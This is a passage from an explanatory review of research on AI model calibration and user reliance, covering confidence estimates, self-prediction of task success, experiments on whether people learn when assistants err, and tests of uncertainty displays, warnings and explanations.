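**Stated confidence.** The simplest method is to ask the model for the percentage chance that it is right. This can be done with any assistant, but the model generates the number like any other text, and it need not match how often the model is right. The number may be close to 100 per cent whether the answer is right or wrong, as with the model on Apple devices.

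**Agreement between repeated answers.** A system can ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks each token, and group the answers that mean the same thing:

agreement = answers in the largest group / all answers

If 7 of 10 replies give the answer 12 and 3 give 10, agreement is 0.7. Grouping replies by meaning solves the problem of different phrasings, but it is much easier for numbers than for two-page letters.

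Agreement between a model's repeated answers can mislead users about its accuracy, because the model may make the same mistake every time. In two of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, models had to list the differences between two pictures. At three levels of reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 answered "none" for nearly every pair and missed all the real differences. Repeating tasks is also expensive. Astra's single run through the physics problems cost about $116, so ten runs would have cost more than $1,100.

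**A classifier of task type.** A separate program sorts each request into a type and looks up how the assistant has done on that type before:

predicted reliability = right answers on past tasks of this type / all past tasks of this type

With OpenAI's figures, such a program would predict 79 per cent for monitoring a training run and 25 per cent for writing serving code. If it sorted equal numbers of both tasks without mistakes, its AUC would be 0.77, within the range that Yona and colleagues report for most published methods. The program would achieve this without using any information about the individual answer.

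The records behind such a classifier can quickly go out of date. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 23 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October the rate had doubled, so a prediction based on the March figure would have been half the actual rate. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so better agents may account for only part of the increase.

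An assistant's accuracy sometimes depends on a feature of the problem that no one can identify until the problem is solved. Sourav and Balwani (*The Tell-Tale Trace*, 2026) tested five openly available models on logic puzzles in which the model had to decide whether any combination of true and false values satisfied a list of conditions. At difficulty levels where Llama3-70B gave both right and wrong answers, it was right 52.6 per cent of the time when a solution existed and 15.9 per cent when none did. Both kinds of puzzle can look the same, so a classifier given only the question may be unable to separate them.

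Sourav and Balwani tested another signal, the sequence of steps in a model's visible reasoning. They labelled each sentence by its function, such as planning, checking or backtracking. Wrong solutions tended to repeat the same kinds of step more often than correct ones. From these patterns, they flagged 80.2 per cent of Llama3-8B's wrong answers before the model gave them, but only 35.7 per cent of Llama3-70B's. The rates differed even though they had adjusted the method to each model, so developers would need to retest such a signal whenever they changed a product's model.

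### Predicting success before and during a task

A warning that an agent may fail is most useful before the agent has spent hours on a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether models could give such a warning. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In the first experiment, the researchers asked models for the probability that they would succeed at each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model's predicted success rate was higher than its actual rate. Most models' estimates still distinguished successes from failures better than chance, as measured by AUC. More capable models were not generally better at this, although newer Claude models did better than older ones.

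In the second experiment, a model received nine offers of paid programming work, one after another. It could decline an offer at no cost. If it accepted, it gained $1 for success or lost $1 for failure. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every offer would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per offer.

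All the models remained overconfident after receiving the results of the offers they had accepted, but some became more selective. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and still earned roughly nothing.

Sonnet 3.5 earned more because it accepted fewer of the tasks it was least confident about, not because it had become better at predicting which tasks it could do. If a model accepts half of all offers and can solve 70 per cent of those it accepts, it earns an average of 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.30), or 20 cents, per offer. If its confidence were unrelated to success, it would solve only half of the tasks it accepted and earn nothing, however selective it became.

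The third experiment used 499 longer tasks that required models to fix problems in real software. The researchers asked for a new estimate each time a model used a tool. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

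The Sonnet models' ability to separate successes from failures improved at first, then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they failed, so by the late steps it was high on both. Someone supervising such an agent might learn more from how early it became confident than from how confident it was near the end. Most of the OpenAI models got better at separating successes from failures as they worked, and several Sonnet models gave better estimates when the researchers asked them to review their finished work.

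Barkan and colleagues had to switch off hidden reasoning in the first two experiments, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before predicting whether it would succeed. Models that reason freely might predict better. The newer models in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* were also overconfident, with some resolution, but they were tested on questions that included images, so that study does not show whether newer agents can predict their success on long programming tasks.

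Overconfidence can do little harm on tasks a model almost always gets right. Astra got 98 per cent of the physics problems right, so even 100 per cent confidence in every answer would have been only 2 percentage points too high on average. Overconfidence can do more harm on tasks where Astra still fails often, such as operating a computer.

### Overconfidence that can and cannot be corrected

Suppose model A states 98 per cent confidence in half its answers and 82 per cent in the other half, and is right 83 and 67 per cent of the time. Model B states 90 per cent for every answer and is right 75 per cent of the time. Both are overconfident by 15 points on average, which a developer can measure on past tasks and subtract:

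corrected confidence = stated confidence − average gap on past tasks

Model A's figures become 83 and 67 per cent, which are exactly right. Model B's all become 75 per cent, which is no more useful than Anna's single average. Subtracting the same amount from every figure doesn't change their order, so the AUC stays at 0.61 for A and 0.5 for B.

If an error counts as a loss of 10 and a check as a loss of 2, the threshold for checking is 20 per cent, as before. Users who believed the original figures would check nothing from either model, and their average loss would be 2.50 per answer. After the correction, model A's users would check only its less confident answers, for an average loss of 1.85, while model B's users would check everything, for a loss of 2.00. The correction helps both groups, but model B's users would need another signal, such as agreement between repeated answers, to tell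 which answers to check.

A single correction works only if an assistant is overconfident by about the same amount on every kind of task and at every stage of work. A developer who measured Astra's overconfidence on physics problems would find almost none, and might then leave a large amount uncorrected on computer tasks. For the Sonnet models, a correction based on estimates at the start of a programming task would have been too small by the end. Developers would have to measure overconfidence separately for different kinds of task and stages of work, and again after each update.

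### What tests without users leave out

The number of errors users accept from a model depends on how easily they can check its work, as well as on its error rate. People could catch nearly all the mistakes in the picture puzzles in half a minute each, if they thought to check. An expert might need a day to find a mistake in a physics problem. An assistant could therefore do more harm on the task where it is more reliable, because few users can check its work there.

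Tests with a single request also leave out conversation. Chandra and colleagues believe that researchers' feedback would substantially improve the accuracy of even the weakest agents, but they did not test this. Some of the weaker agents' mistakes would have been obvious to an expert. For example, two agents used formulas for five dimensions in a problem about four. A student who missed that mistake could not have given the feedback needed to correct it.

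The mix of tasks in a benchmark may also differ from what people ask for in practice. OpenAI's figures come from real assignments, but they depend on which tasks its researchers chose to give the agents. If the researchers assigned only the simplest serving code because they already distrusted the agents with the rest, the agents' success rate on all serving code would be lower than 25 per cent. It would be higher if the researchers wrote the simple code themselves and assigned only code they had tried and failed to write.

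## Experiments on whether users learn where an assistant errs

Few users see test results for their assistant. They learn what it can do from its answers to their own questions, and they can judge its reliability only if they find out whether those answers were right. In an experiment, researchers can control how often the assistant errs and whether participants see the correct answers.

### Learning how reliable one assistant is

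*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,050 people. Each person answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, choosing between two answers and stating how confident they were. Most then discussed five of the questions with a language model and answered those again. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, which gave it a good, mixed or bad record. In the fifth, it argued against the person's own answer. Only some people were told the correct answer after each conversation.

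The table gives the share of people who switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Good record | Mixed record | Bad record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: assistant | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: assistant | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: assistant | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: assistant | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: assistant | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
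| 4: another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the person felt unsure about, which is why so many people switched. In the third, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence. The third experiment gives the best test of feedback because it assigned feedback at random. With feedback, people followed the assistant with the good record far more often than the one that had given four wrong answers in a row. Without feedback, they followed the one with the bad record slightly more often, but the difference was not significant.

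Feedback did not protect people from the good assistant's first mistake. In the third experiment, the assistant's last answer was always wrong, so the 67 per cent is an overreliance rate. These people had correctly learned that the assistant was usually right, and most of them gave up a correct answer because of what they had learned. They could not tell from the assistant's record that it would be wrong on this question.

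People also followed the bad assistant more than its record justified. When a question has only two answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can choose the opposite of its advice. Yet in the first experiment, 61 per cent of people switched to the answer of an assistant that had just been wrong four times. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance. The same people rated the assistant's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so many relied on an assistant they said they did not trust. They earned nothing for correct answers, and some may not have thought it worth the effort to resist its advice.

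*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) argues that designers should distinguish between users who do not learn from feedback and users who change their beliefs but not their behaviour. For the first group, designers can try presenting the evidence in another form, such as a running total of right and wrong answers. The second group needs help turning the belief into a decision.

People without feedback did notice some errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, they switched answers in 81 per cent of cases when the assistant disagreed with them and was right, and in 48 per cent when it disagreed and was wrong. But resisting false claims did not make them more wary of the assistant later. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. Such caution would have been sensible, because a user's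 own certainty is a poor substitute for feedback. The researchers had picked tricky questions, and 45 per cent of the answers that people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong.

In the fourth experiment, some people had another participant as their adviser instead of a language model. Across all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with them from the start, people ended up agreeing with the model 83 per cent of the time and with the human adviser 65 per cent. In the fifth conversation, where the adviser always disagreed, the averages were about 71 per cent for the model and 48 per cent for the human adviser.

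The model may have argued better than the human advisers, so this gap does not prove that people trust machines more than other people. Its messages were about four times as long, and when it argued for a right answer it made false statements in 5 per cent of conversations, compared with 35 per cent for the human advisers. The researchers also did not tell participants which kind of adviser they had, and about half of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI.

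Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in assistants starts high and is lost rather than gained. The high starting point is well supported, but the claim that trust is not gained is much less certain. In the fourth experiment, people accepted the model's answer in 83 per cent of first conversations in which it disagreed with them, before it had any record. After four right answers, the figure was 90 per cent, which was not a significant rise. But this comparison was uneven, because the model was right in most of those first conversations and only half of the last ones, and people accept right answers somewhat more readily. The researchers also made a fairer comparison, using only first conversations in which the model was equally likely to be right or wrong. The starting figure was then 74 per cent. A good record raised it by 16 points and a mixed record lowered it by 19, so people gained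 about as much trust as they lost. The gain was only just significant (p = .041), and it disappeared when the analysis used all the first conversations.

The main limitation for users of a real assistant is that each participant in these experiments used only one assistant, and reliability varied between assistants but not between tasks. Participants could learn that their assistant was bad, but not that it was good at probability and bad at physics. The experiments therefore test whether people can adjust their overall trust in an assistant, but do not test whether they can adjust it for each task.

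### Learning a pattern of errors

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested whether people can learn which cases a system gets wrong. Participants played a game in which objects of different shapes, sizes and colours moved along an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin labelled each one as defective or not. Players could accept Marvin's answer, which earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button to get the correct answer and earn nothing. Accepting was worthwhile only if Marvin's chance of being wrong was below 20 per cent, the same threshold as in the earlier example of when to check an assistant.

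The players could not judge the objects themselves, because the researchers had decided at random which ones counted as defective. To earn money, the players had to find the pattern in Marvin's errors. For example, Marvin might be wrong about every small circle and right about everything else.

On average, players got closer to the best possible score as they played, but learning could be slow. One player lost money on a small red circle and stopped accepting Marvin's answers on small red circles. She then lost money on small blue ones and avoided those too. After another mistake on a red one, she worked out that the colour did not matter. Most of her mistakes came in the first 45 rounds. The pattern in Marvin's errors involved only two of each object's three features.

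Players did worse when the pattern had two parts, such as red squares and small circles, and when the objects had more features. They also found irregular errors harder to learn. When Marvin was wrong about 70 or 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the pattern and never wrong about the others, players still improved. When it was wrong about 85 per cent of the objects that fitted and 15 per cent of those that did not, they hardly improved and made the best choice only about half the time.

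The payments may partly explain that last result. When Marvin had a 15 per cent error rate on objects outside the pattern, accepting its answer on one of them earned an average of 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when it was never wrong on them. Players therefore lost very little by giving up on Marvin altogether, and had less reason to keep looking for the pattern. The researchers removed the worst-performing quarter of players from the results to exclude people who were not trying. This probably also excluded some who tried and failed, so the results may make learning look easier than it was.

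Assistants' errors are more like those in the hardest version of the game, because an assistant usually gets some answers wrong even on its best tasks and some right even on its worst. Players also knew that the pattern had to involve a visible feature such as shape, size or colour, whereas chat users have no list of features to consider.

### Generalising from one answer to another

Users cannot try every kind of question, so they have to guess how an assistant will do on new ones from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make these guesses. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them the model's answer to a different question, and asked whether their estimate had changed. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from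 79 kinds of task.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. They did not expect a model's knowledge of television comedies to reveal anything about its arithmetic. To get enough examples of changed estimates, the researchers trained a small language model to predict which pairs would produce them, then used more of those pairs. It predicted that people would change their estimate after 46 per cent of wrong answers and 32 per cent of right ones.

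People therefore do not treat an assistant as equally good at everything. They expect it to do about equally well on questions they see as related, but often it does not. In one example, Llama-2 70B correctly tracked the positions of three football players as they swapped places. People who saw this became more confident that it could solve a similar puzzle with almost the same wording, but it got that one wrong.

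Vafa and colleagues show that a better model can do worse in practice because users overestimate what it can do. For example, one model might be able to do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user who recognizes the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic and get no wrong answers. If the user assumes that the second can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, a third of its answers will be wrong.

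The researchers also compared eight real models and report that larger ones did worse when mistakes were costly, but the evidence for this is weak. At the strictest setting, the score depends almost entirely on how doubtful people would be about the questions a model gets wrong. GPT-4 had the lowest score, 0.379, and the small model Alpaca had the highest, 0.392. These scores mean people would expect either model to answer correctly a little over 60 per cent of the questions it gets wrong. A difference of about one percentage point, from a sample of 500 pairs of questions, is little basis for ranking the models. The more important result is that people would be this confident in all eight models on the questions each gets wrong, although it comes from predicted beliefs rather than from asking people about each model.

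People make these wrong guesses partly because they assume that what is hard for people is hard for AI. In laboratory experiments, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024, *Human Learning about AI*) found that when an AI fails at a task humans find easy, or succeeds at one they find hard, people treat the result as strong evidence about its general ability. Someone who reasons this way would expect an assistant that solves research problems in physics to have no trouble with the picture puzzles described earlier. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated a system that had to spot people near railway tracks. Missing a person lowered its ratings by about 30 points even when the person was barely visible, and by about 12 more when a human would easily have seen them.

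In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected the same result from an experiment with 577 American adults but did not find it. Participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then stated how much they would pay to use the tool on new diagrams, where they would write the instructions themselves and earn 50 cents if the tool succeeded. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, not a significant difference. Participants had also seen a summary of the results, including the percentage of errors, and this may have led them to give more weight to the number of failures than to the kind.

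Participants bid less to use the tool after seeing it fail more often, but the drop was smaller than it should have been. Someone who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration would value a chance to use it at 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five. Actual bids fell only from 27 to 21 cents. This implies that expected success rates fell by 12 percentage points when reliability had fallen by 40, a slope of 0.3. Some participants may have doubted their own ability to write good instructions, which would lower bids for a good tool more than for a bad one. The reported results are averages over all the new diagrams, so they do not show whether people bid less for the kind of diagram on which they had seen the tool fail.

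### One assistant with three tasks

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) came closer to testing resolution. Its 240 participants used a single simulated assistant for three tasks, in varying order. The assistant was right on 30 per cent of grammar questions, 60 per cent of travel-planning questions and 90 per cent of questions about pictures. Each task had ten questions. For each question, participants either answered it themselves or let the assistant answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would get the next one right.

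People let the assistant answer more often on travel and pictures than on grammar, where it was always least accurate. They may have learned where it erred, or they may have kept the grammar questions for themselves because they felt able to judge a sentence without help. The second explanation fits the study's finding that people who were more confident in themselves relied on the assistant less. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by varying which task had the lowest accuracy.

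Beliefs about the assistant's accuracy also carried over from one task to the next. When a person's estimate at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate for the next task was about 3 points higher. Someone who finished the picture questions expecting 90 per cent accuracy instead of 60 would therefore start the grammar questions with an estimate about 9 points higher, although the assistant got most of those questions wrong.

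Biswas and colleagues consider this carryover irrational and argue that people should start afresh with each unrelated task. That is too strict, because a model that does well on one test often does well on others. Someone who doesn't know how well an assistant handles grammar therefore has some reason to expect more from one that has just done well at something else. Carrying over a third of the difference could be a reasonable first guess, but it becomes a problem if people stick to that guess once they have evidence about the new task.

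The guess tended to persist, because people learned slowly. The researchers asked them in advance how much one right or one wrong answer would change their estimate, and the estimates then moved about half as far as those replies implied. For example, a person might expect 70 per cent accuracy and give this expectation as much weight as ten answers they have seen. If the assistant then got three of ten grammar questions right, their estimate should fall to 50 per cent, the equivalent of 10 right answers out of 20. If it moved only half as far, it would be about 60 per cent, twice the assistant's true accuracy of 30 per cent. Even someone who started with this belief and updated it fully would be 20 points too high after ten questions with immediate feedback, which is more evidence than many users get about a given task.

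### Teaching users where a model fails

If people learn slowly by themselves, developers could find a model's weak areas and teach them to users, for instance by showing well-chosen examples. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) assumed that a person faced with a new case remembers the most similar example and expects the AI to do as well or as badly as it did there. They used this assumption to work out which small set of examples would teach the most, then tested the method on crowd workers who answered questions that required combining several facts. Workers who drew the right lessons from the examples performed better afterwards, but they may have been more attentive to begin with, so the examples may not fully explain their better performance.

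Another method is to teach users short rules, such as "do not use the model for linear equations in one variable". In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar and colleagues used a program to group the cases in which a model did badly, and a language model to describe each group. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) describes the results as mixed. After the lessons, people classified images more accurately with an image-recognition system, but they did not answer exam questions more accurately with GPT-3.5.

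Stringham and colleagues investigated why the lessons failed with the language model. They first checked whether its errors formed groups worth teaching, meaning groups in which at least a third of its answers were wrong. They found such groups in school mathematics problems covering 49 skills. GPT-3.5 had five weak skills, which accounted for 37.6 per cent of its errors, while the stronger GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2 per cent. A user who always distrusted GPT-4o on that skill and trusted it on everything else would still accept 89 per cent of its wrong answers. If this holds for newer models, users of better models will have fewer weaknesses to learn, but learning them will prevent a smaller share of the errors.

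Automatic methods were also not very good at finding the weak areas. Asking a language model to describe what the failed cases had in common came close to finding them in some tests, but the grouping method from the 2023 work did not. People may therefore have learned rules that were partly wrong.

The third problem was how to measure whether teaching worked. Someone can learn when a model will fail and still not know the right answer, so their score will not improve. Stringham and colleagues therefore asked people to predict whether the model would answer each question correctly. Teaching improved these predictions, but it did not make people and the model more accurate together.

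Neither measure separates overreliance from underreliance, and a rule can reduce one by increasing the other. In a group where a third of the model's answers are wrong, a user who refuses to use the model gives up two correct answers for every error avoided. A user who takes the rule as advice to check can catch the errors and keep the correct answers. Checking is worthwhile there because the error rate is above the earlier 20 per cent threshold. Rules for when to check would therefore be better than rules for when to stop using the model, at least when people are able to check.

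Updates can also make users' knowledge of where an AI errs out of date. Bansal and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which an update made an AI more accurate but made its users perform worse, because the new version made mistakes on cases where they had learned to trust it.

### Why errors are harder to learn by task

Users need more experience to learn an assistant's error rate on each task than to learn its overall error rate, because each answer is evidence about only one task. If someone asks 100 questions, learns whether each answer was right, and finds 10 errors, they know the overall error rate to within about 6 percentage points. But if the questions were spread evenly over ten kinds of task, they have seen only ten answers for each. On a task where the assistant is wrong 10 per cent of the time, they have a 35 per cent chance of seeing no errors.

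The user also has to decide which questions belong to the same task. A request to compare two mortgages could count as arithmetic, finance or reading, and the assistant may be reliable at one of these but not another. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants learned to predict from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was right, even in a version where higher confidence meant lower accuracy. But they had one number to watch and many chances to compare it with the result, whereas a chat user does not know in advance whether errors depend on the topic, the length of the request or a single word.

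Feedback is also much worse outside the laboratory. A driver can see within seconds that the car has left its lane, but Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial, dietary or career advice may take a long time to appear. Other results are ambiguous. Someone turned down for a job after an assistant rewrote their application cannot tell whether the new wording was at fault. Some questions, such as what a friend's silence means, may never get a definite answer. People may therefore get the least feedback on the tasks where they most need advice.

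Even when users can check an answer, they tend to have little reason to do so unless they already doubt it, and this can preserve a mistaken belief. For example, a user might think an assistant is bad at tax and good at travel, when it is wrong about 5 per cent of tax questions and 20 per cent of travel questions. If she asks 50 questions on each and checks only the tax answers, she finds two or three tax errors and none of the ten travel errors, unless one of those causes a problem she notices. Her experience then seems to confirm that the assistant is worse at tax. The experiments by Jones and colleagues and by Biswas and colleagues don't address this problem, because the researchers chose which answers came with feedback.

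She could avoid it by checking a few answers at random, including ones she trusts. If she checked ten of the 50 travel answers, she would have about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one error. These checks would seem wasteful to her under the rule for when checking is worthwhile, because she believes that travel answers are almost always right. But the rule counts only the error that a check might catch in the answer being checked, and leaves out what she would learn about the next 50.

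## Experiments with confidence signals, warnings and sources

Users learn slowly where an assistant errs, so designers have tried to help them judge each answer. An interface can show how confident the model is, shade doubtful words, link to sources or warn that the assistant makes mistakes. These additions improve users' resolution only if they reduce overreliance by more than they increase underreliance.

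Suppose people accept 60 per cent of an assistant's wrong answers and reject 10 per cent of its right ones. A stern warning then makes them reject a fifth of the answers, right or wrong, that they would have accepted. Overreliance falls from 60 to 48 per cent, but underreliance rises from 10 to 28 per cent, so the warning fails the test. A good confidence score might instead reduce overreliance to 40 per cent and raise underreliance to only 12 per cent. The two rates add up to 70 at first, 76 with the warning and 52 with the score.

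The sum gives overreliance and underreliance equal weight, which makes sense when half the answers are wrong, as in most of these experiments. If only 5 per cent are wrong, a one-point rise in underreliance makes users reject 19 right answers for every wrong answer that a one-point fall in overreliance keeps them from accepting. A signal that barely passes in the laboratory could therefore do harm with a more accurate assistant, unless the assistant's errors are very serious or users respond to doubt by checking the answer instead of rejecting it.

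### Uncertainty put into words

The opening words of an answer can greatly change how many people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4 per cent of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent on one that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92 per cent on one that began "I'm entirely sure it's". All the published percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" (68 per cent) could therefore be chance, but the gap between "not sure" and "entirely sure" is far too large to be.

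Phrases that express confidence or doubt help only if they match how reliable the answers are, with doubt expressed mostly before wrong answers. Saying "I'm entirely sure" before a wrong answer is especially harmful, because nearly everyone will accept the answer.

*I'm Not Sure, But...* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested expressions of uncertainty on people answering medical questions with a search engine that used a language model. Participants could also look for answers elsewhere. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers in that experiment, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. According to *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), participants with the AI looked elsewhere less often than those without it, and were less accurate.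 Expressing uncertainty can therefore prevent some errors while the assistant still leaves people less accurate than an ordinary search would.

### Marks on words, arguments and whole answers

Villavicencio and colleagues studied whether the position of the uncertainty within a reply matters. They gave 192 Americans eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether spironolactone is an approved drug for acne. Everyone saw the same four right and four wrong replies from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Participants could open links or search the web before answering.

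The researchers divided people into four equal groups. One saw no information about uncertainty. Another saw words shaded in red, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a percentage of uncertainty. The fourth saw a single percentage for the whole reply, which the model had generated when prompted.

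| Uncertainty shown | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 17% |
| On words | 57% | 11% |
| On arguments | 52% | 18% |
| On the whole answer | 55% | 23% |

None of the three displays passes the test. Shaded words led to a statistically significant rise in how often people agreed with the assistant, but the rise was about the same for right and wrong answers. Participants may have taken the many unshaded words as reassurance. With a single percentage, people agreed less often with right answers and more often with wrong ones, although these changes were small enough to be chance. Accuracy and time per question did not differ significantly between the groups.

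People checked less when they saw the diagram. They opened links for 32 per cent of the questions, compared with 56 per cent when no uncertainty was shown, and searched the web for 25 per cent, compared with 34. The size of the drop in link use is uncertain, because another analysis in the paper gives the diagram group's rates as only 12 per cent for right answers and 20 per cent for wrong ones. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool had already summarised the key information.

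People with the diagram were also better at choosing which answers to check. They searched the web for 34 per cent of the wrong answers and 16 per cent of the right ones, while the group without uncertainty information showed no significant difference between the two. A good signal should produce this pattern, but their final answers were no more accurate. They may have failed to find or understand the evidence when they searched. One participant reported searching the web carefully and being highly confident, but got only half the questions right.

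### Different meanings of "confidence"

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight young Americans about possible confidence displays. Some thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate, or how much of it came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the AI had already verified the answer, so she would not need to. Several switched between meanings within one interview. A score of 85 per cent could therefore lead one user to check an answer and another to accept it unchecked.

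The researchers then showed 5,151 American AI users one screenshot each of a chatbot's reply. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a pushed block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The reply was right or wrong and came either without an indicator or with one of these:

- a label saying high or low confidence
- the same information in a separate chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85 or 30
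- icons for sources
- icons for sources with a sentence expressing high or low confidence.

The researchers made up the confidence levels and showed high and low confidence with both right and wrong answers, so the signals carried no information about accuracy. Participants still rated high-confidence replies as more accurate than low-confidence ones, at 3.77 and 3.62 on a five-point scale. Their ratings also averaged 3.77 for right answers and 3.62 for wrong ones, even though one of the wrong answers recommended watering a snake plant every day. The confidence signals therefore affected their judgement as much as whether the answers were right.

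These effects are small, and the experiment did not measure overreliance or underreliance, because participants rated a picture and had no decision to make. In a separate survey of 1,000 people, about 95 per cent said they sometimes checked a chatbot's answers. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking.

Once participants learned whether the reply was right, the type of indicator no longer significantly affected their trust. Warren and colleagues conclude that people ultimately judge systems by their accuracy. But users of real assistants often don't find out whether a reply is right, so the ratings participants gave before they knew are more relevant to them.

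Warren and colleagues also found that wrong answers given with high confidence damaged trust especially badly, and they suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable. Lowering confidence scores helps if they are too high. Once they are not, lowering every score further would have the same weakness as a general warning, because it would also make people doubt right answers.

Participants rated medical answers as less accurate than gardening or maths answers, although all three topics had both right and wrong versions. They had seen only one reply, so they could not have based this difference on the chatbot's record. They may have expected the chatbot to be less reliable on medical questions, or they may have been more cautious because a wrong dose is dangerous. The researchers write that confidence indicators seemed less effective for medical questions, but in their analysis of perceived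 accuracy, the effect of high or low confidence did not differ significantly between topics.

### General warnings

A warning that appears under every answer can only make people more careful in general, because it doesn't show which answers are wrong. The extra care helps if people can find the errors themselves.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared such a warning with two other changes to an assistant's advice. They recruited 400 crowdworkers, who each answered two difficult reasoning questions from the admission test for American law schools and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered once by themselves, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. The researchers selected roughly equal amounts of good and bad advice.

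One group saw plain advice with an explanation. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw words shaded pink if the model had given them a probability below about 61 per cent, and red if below about 37 per cent. The fourth saw an argument or calculation that left out the answer, so people had to work out which answer it supported. The fourth version made people think before accepting the advice, but did not show them whether the advice was good.

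All three changes reduced overreliance, but they generally did not make people better at deciding when to follow the advice. Warren and colleagues note that shading also made people more likely to reject right answers, whereas in the medical experiment shaded words increased agreement. One possible reason for the difference is that Bo and colleagues' participants already had their own answer to return to when they saw red words in the advice, while the medical participants could see the assistant's reply before committing to an answer.

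None of the changes significantly improved performance. Participants across all groups answered 36 per cent of the law-school questions correctly before the advice and 46 per cent after it. They would have scored 62 per cent if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the model had it. On the jars, advice left the average error almost unchanged, at 47 per cent of the true number.

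Participants also rated their confidence before and after seeing the advice. In some conditions, they became more confident after following bad advice or rejecting good advice, whereas people who can recognize their poor decisions should become less confident after making them. This added confidence could make errors harder to correct, because people who feel surer have less reason to check.

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of the studies, a standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes made little difference to how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Warnings about particular weaknesses looked more promising. In another study, descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people notice its errors in three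 domains.

Such descriptions, like the lessons about weak areas that Mozannar and colleagues tested, depend on finding the weak areas first. Blanchard and colleagues point out that none of the studies they reviewed tested whether people were more careful with some topics than with others. Warren and colleagues compared three topics, but asked only for ratings. It is therefore still unclear whether a warning about medical doses, for example, would make people check doses more without making them doubt everything else.

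### Explanations and sources

Wrong answers can come with fluent explanations, even though an explanation seems to give users something to judge. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each while thinking aloud. People accepted ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. Their average confidence was slightly higher after accepting wrong answers than right ones.

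Many participants judged an answer by how well ChatGPT explained it. One said they would rely on an answer more if it came with more explanation. Participants became suspicious when they saw contradictions, such as the claims in one reply that Paris had hosted more Summer Olympics than Tokyo and that both had hosted twice. Follow-up questions rarely changed participants' final answers. When participants tried the same questions again with suggested prompts such as "I think you are wrong. Try again", they gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

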